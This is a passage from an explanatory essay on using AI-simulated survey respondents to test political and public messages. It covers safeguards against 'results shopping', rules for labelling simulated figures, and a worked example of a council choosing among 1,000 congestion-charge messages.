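The high-stakes rule partly addresses the worry about a party that tests ten thousand slogans, since the winning slogan would have to be tested on real voters if the party used it in a paid campaign. But focus groups are too small to measure well how that slogan performs. They usually have six to ten members, so three groups might contain 24 people, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points. Focus groups can show why a message offends people, but the party needs an experiment to find out which of two good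 messages works better. The rules allow experiments but don't specify when a party needs one.

Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its view. The faction is then optimizing over simulators instead of messages. Their safeguards include a written record of each simulation's design, separate teams to commission and interpret the simulation, people inside the party who can demand a human test, and outside audits when the stakes are high. They would forbid simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, tuning messages to discourage people from voting, and tuning disinformation.

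### Labels that stay with the number

Novelli and colleagues say that parties should separate simulated results from human evidence in internal reports, and should never present simulated results to outsiders as public opinion. When AI agents join a group of real people, the participants should know beforehand.

Where a label appears matters as much as whether there is one. For example, Heartland Forward's press release put its disclosure near the end, and Axios repeated the 88% figure without it. The word "simulated" should therefore be in the same sentence as the number. This will matter more as synthetic panels spread, and *AI polls are fake polls* reports that the large survey companies Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing them.

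A label for a corrected estimate should give the numbers of real and simulated people separately. With 200 people, 100,000 agents and a correlation of 0.2 between simulated and real answers, the margin of error is about 6.8 points, but counting the agents as respondents would make it 0.3 points. For an optimized message, readers also need to know how many versions the team compared and whether the final figure comes from people whose responses weren't used to choose the winner.

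### Choosing among 1,000 messages

Suppose a council has 1,000 possible messages about its congestion charge and enough money for 2,000 human answers. Each person rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message, and the change in their rating counts as one answer. The council could proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at any scores, remove messages that make false claims or hide who will pay. Suppose 1,000 remain.
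2. Run the quality checks, and use simulated readers to find ambiguous survey questions.
3. Score every message with several different simulators and average the results.
4. Take the eight highest-scoring messages, skipping any that are nearly the same as one already on the list.
5. Show each of the eight to 150 real people, and keep the one with the largest average change. This uses 1,200 answers.
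6. Show the winner to 400 new people and the council's current leaflet to another 400. Report the gain from these 800 answers only.
7. Give those 800 people the full facts about the charge and ask them once more. If the winner's advantage disappears, don't use it.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for the messages' real effects, 6 for the averaged simulators' errors and 20 for individual people's changes, and that all three follow bell curves.

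| How the council chooses | Real people used to choose | Winner's real advantage over an average message |
|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated score | 0 | 2.1 points |
| All 1,000 messages, two people each | 2,000 | 0.9 points |
| Eight random messages, 150 people each | 1,200 | 2.2 points |
| Eight highest simulated scores, 150 people each | 1,200 | 3.8 points |

The simulators would predict an advantage of about 20 points for the message they rank highest. The test in step 5 is much closer to the true figure, but it still overestimates its winner's advantage, at about 5.3 points instead of 3.8, which is why step 6 needs new people. If the current leaflet is about average, step 6 will typically show a gain of about 3.8 points, give or take 2.8. Prediction-powered inference would add little at that stage. With a correlation of 0.2, the 800 people would provide as much precision as 833, and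 the margin would shrink from 2.8 points to 2.7.

The human test also limits the damage from a bad simulator. Even if the simulator shortlisted all eight messages because of meaningless accidents of wording, the council would do about as well as if it had tested eight random messages. If the winner does no better than the current leaflet in step 6, the council can keep that leaflet.

A council choosing the charge itself can't follow step 5, because it can't impose a different charge on each of eight groups of 150 residents. It can show people descriptions of the eight charges, but it will learn only what they think of the descriptions. To learn how they respond to paying, it would have to try the winning charge in one district, or for a few months, with a date set in advance for deciding whether to keep it.
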